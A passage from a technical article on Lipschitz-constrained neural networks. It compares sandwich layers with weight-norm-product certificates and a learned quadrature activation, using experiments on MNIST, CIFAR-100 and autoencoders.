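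$$2\sqrt{2} \, u^\top \Delta h - 2 \, \lVert u \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \Delta h \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \Delta h - \sqrt{2} \, u \rVert_2^2 \le \lVert \Delta h \rVert_2^2 .$$

This proof again works only for activations with slopes between 0 and 1. For example, with $\Psi = I$, $B = (1, 0)^\top$, $A = \mathrm{diag}(0, 1)$ and no bias, a ReLU layer always outputs zero. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin makes the second output $2\min(h, 0)$, which has slope 2 for negative $h$.

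When two sandwich layers follow each other, the last matrix of one and the first matrix of the next combine into an ordinary weight matrix,

$$W_i = 2 \, \Psi_i^{-1} B_i A_{i-1}^\top \Psi_{i-1} .$$

The result is a standard feed-forward network whose neighboring weight matrices share parameters. Scaling the input and output each by $\sqrt{L}$ gives the network a Lipschitz bound of $L$. Wang and Manchester prove that the formula can produce every set of weights that satisfies the LipSDP inequality with positive multipliers. Training therefore needs neither a fixed $T$ nor a semidefinite program. The construction does not cover skip connections.

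The function $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ shows what this adds to layers with normalized weights. Take $\Psi = I$ and

$$B = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

With biases 0 and $-1$, the layer outputs $(g, -g)/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying this by a final row $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has norm 1, gives $g$. The certified Lipschitz bound is 1, although the two weight matrices of the ordinary network each have norm $\sqrt{2}$.

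### Whether tighter certificates help training

Training with a loose bound rules out networks that would have met the requirement. Wang and Manchester tested how much this matters by fitting a square wave, which a network fits best by becoming as steep as its bound allows. The table shows the steepest slope they found in each trained network, as a percentage of its certified bound. The certified bounds for AOL and orthogonal layers are products of norms.

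| Certified bound | AOL | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 74.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 72.8% | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 47.9% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 94.0% |

In the sandwich network with a certified Lipschitz bound of 1, the product of the weight norms was 65.9. Training that required this product to be at most 1 would have excluded those weights.

Wang and Manchester also compared image classifiers on CIFAR-100, where a sandwich network reached 57.5% accuracy and an orthogonal network of the same size reached 52.2%. Under attacks of Euclidean length up to 36/255, their accuracies fell to 48.5% and 42.5%, respectively. These lower accuracies were measured against particular attacks, so they do not certify robustness. Wang and Manchester's comparison of certified accuracy with SLL used the figures that Araujo and colleagues later corrected, so it does not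 establish which method is better.

#### The case for the product

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, argue that the weight-norm product can work better in training than SDP-based methods. They cite a 2026 survey by Manchester, Wang and Barbara among the works that treat semidefinite programming as a leading approach to Lipschitz-constrained learning, but argue that a bound's looseness on ordinary networks matters less when training can reduce it. Many sets of weights compute the same function, and a penalty on the product favors those for which the product is tight. For example, $\mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12, 2)$ multiply to the identity, but their norms multiply to 4, while two identity matrices compute the same function with a norm product of 1.

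Some of this looseness can be removed after training. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST, the product was 26.78, and ECLipsE gave 17.88 in almost five minutes. Kuang and colleagues rescaled the neurons to minimize the product and got 21.94 in 31 seconds, slightly more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. The product of 65.9 in the sandwich network may therefore partly reflect how its neurons are scaled.

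They also replace the activation. Their quadrature activation sends each pre-activation $z$ to the pair

$$\big(\lambda \cos(z/\lambda), \; \lambda \sin(z/\lambda)\big) ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive parameter that the network learns. The derivative of this pair always has length 1, so no neuron ever switches off. A shift of the input only mixes the sine and cosine, so the next weight matrix can take over the role of the biases. Waves that cancel each other then show up as small weights, which the product takes into account. The slopes of sine and cosine range from $-1$ to 1, so SLL and sandwich layers cannot use this activation.

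Kuang and colleagues add $\mu$ times the product to the training loss. At regular intervals, they multiply $\mu$ by the ratio of the current product to the target bound, which strengthens the penalty when the product exceeds the bound and weakens it when the product is below it.

#### Results at equal bounds

Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers at ten target bounds between 10 and 100. The table gives the training loss for five of them. The last two columns use the product as the certificate.

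| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with product | Quadrature with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.40 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.05 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.30 \times 10^{-3}$ | $5.48 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 16.7 | $4.17 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.16 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.22 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.66 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 27.8 | $4.86 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.04 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.04 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.70 \times 10^{-6}$ |
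| 46.4 | $8.02 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.60 \times 10^{-6}$ | $9.28 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.07 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 100 | $2.09 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.93 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8.40 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The quadrature network had the lowest loss at the seven largest bounds, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. These networks differ in both activation and certificate, so the two feed-forward ReLU networks give a closer comparison of the certificates. Between those two, the tighter certificate gave a lower loss when the bound was small. At a bound of 10, the network using the product had 7.5 times the loss of the sandwich network. The sandwich network stayed ahead up to a bound of 46.4, and the network using the product was slightly better at the three largest bounds.

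These differences had little effect on MNIST test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound. Kuang and colleagues do not report certified accuracy.

The second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. Each network had a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a norm learned during training. The quadrature network's training error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method, at all five levels of compression. The other networks did about as well as the linear method or worse. With 128 numbers per image, the mean squared error per pixel was 0.0034 for the quadrature network, 0.0043 for the linear method, 0.0060 for ReLU with the product and 0.0078 for the sandwich network.

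At every other level of compression, the sandwich network also had a higher error than the ReLU network that used the weight-norm product, though the two were almost equal at one level. The tighter certificate cannot be the cause, because any ReLU network whose weight-norm product is at most 1 also satisfies the LipSDP inequality with $\rho = 1$. A sandwich network of the same shape can therefore represent it, but training did not find these better solutions.
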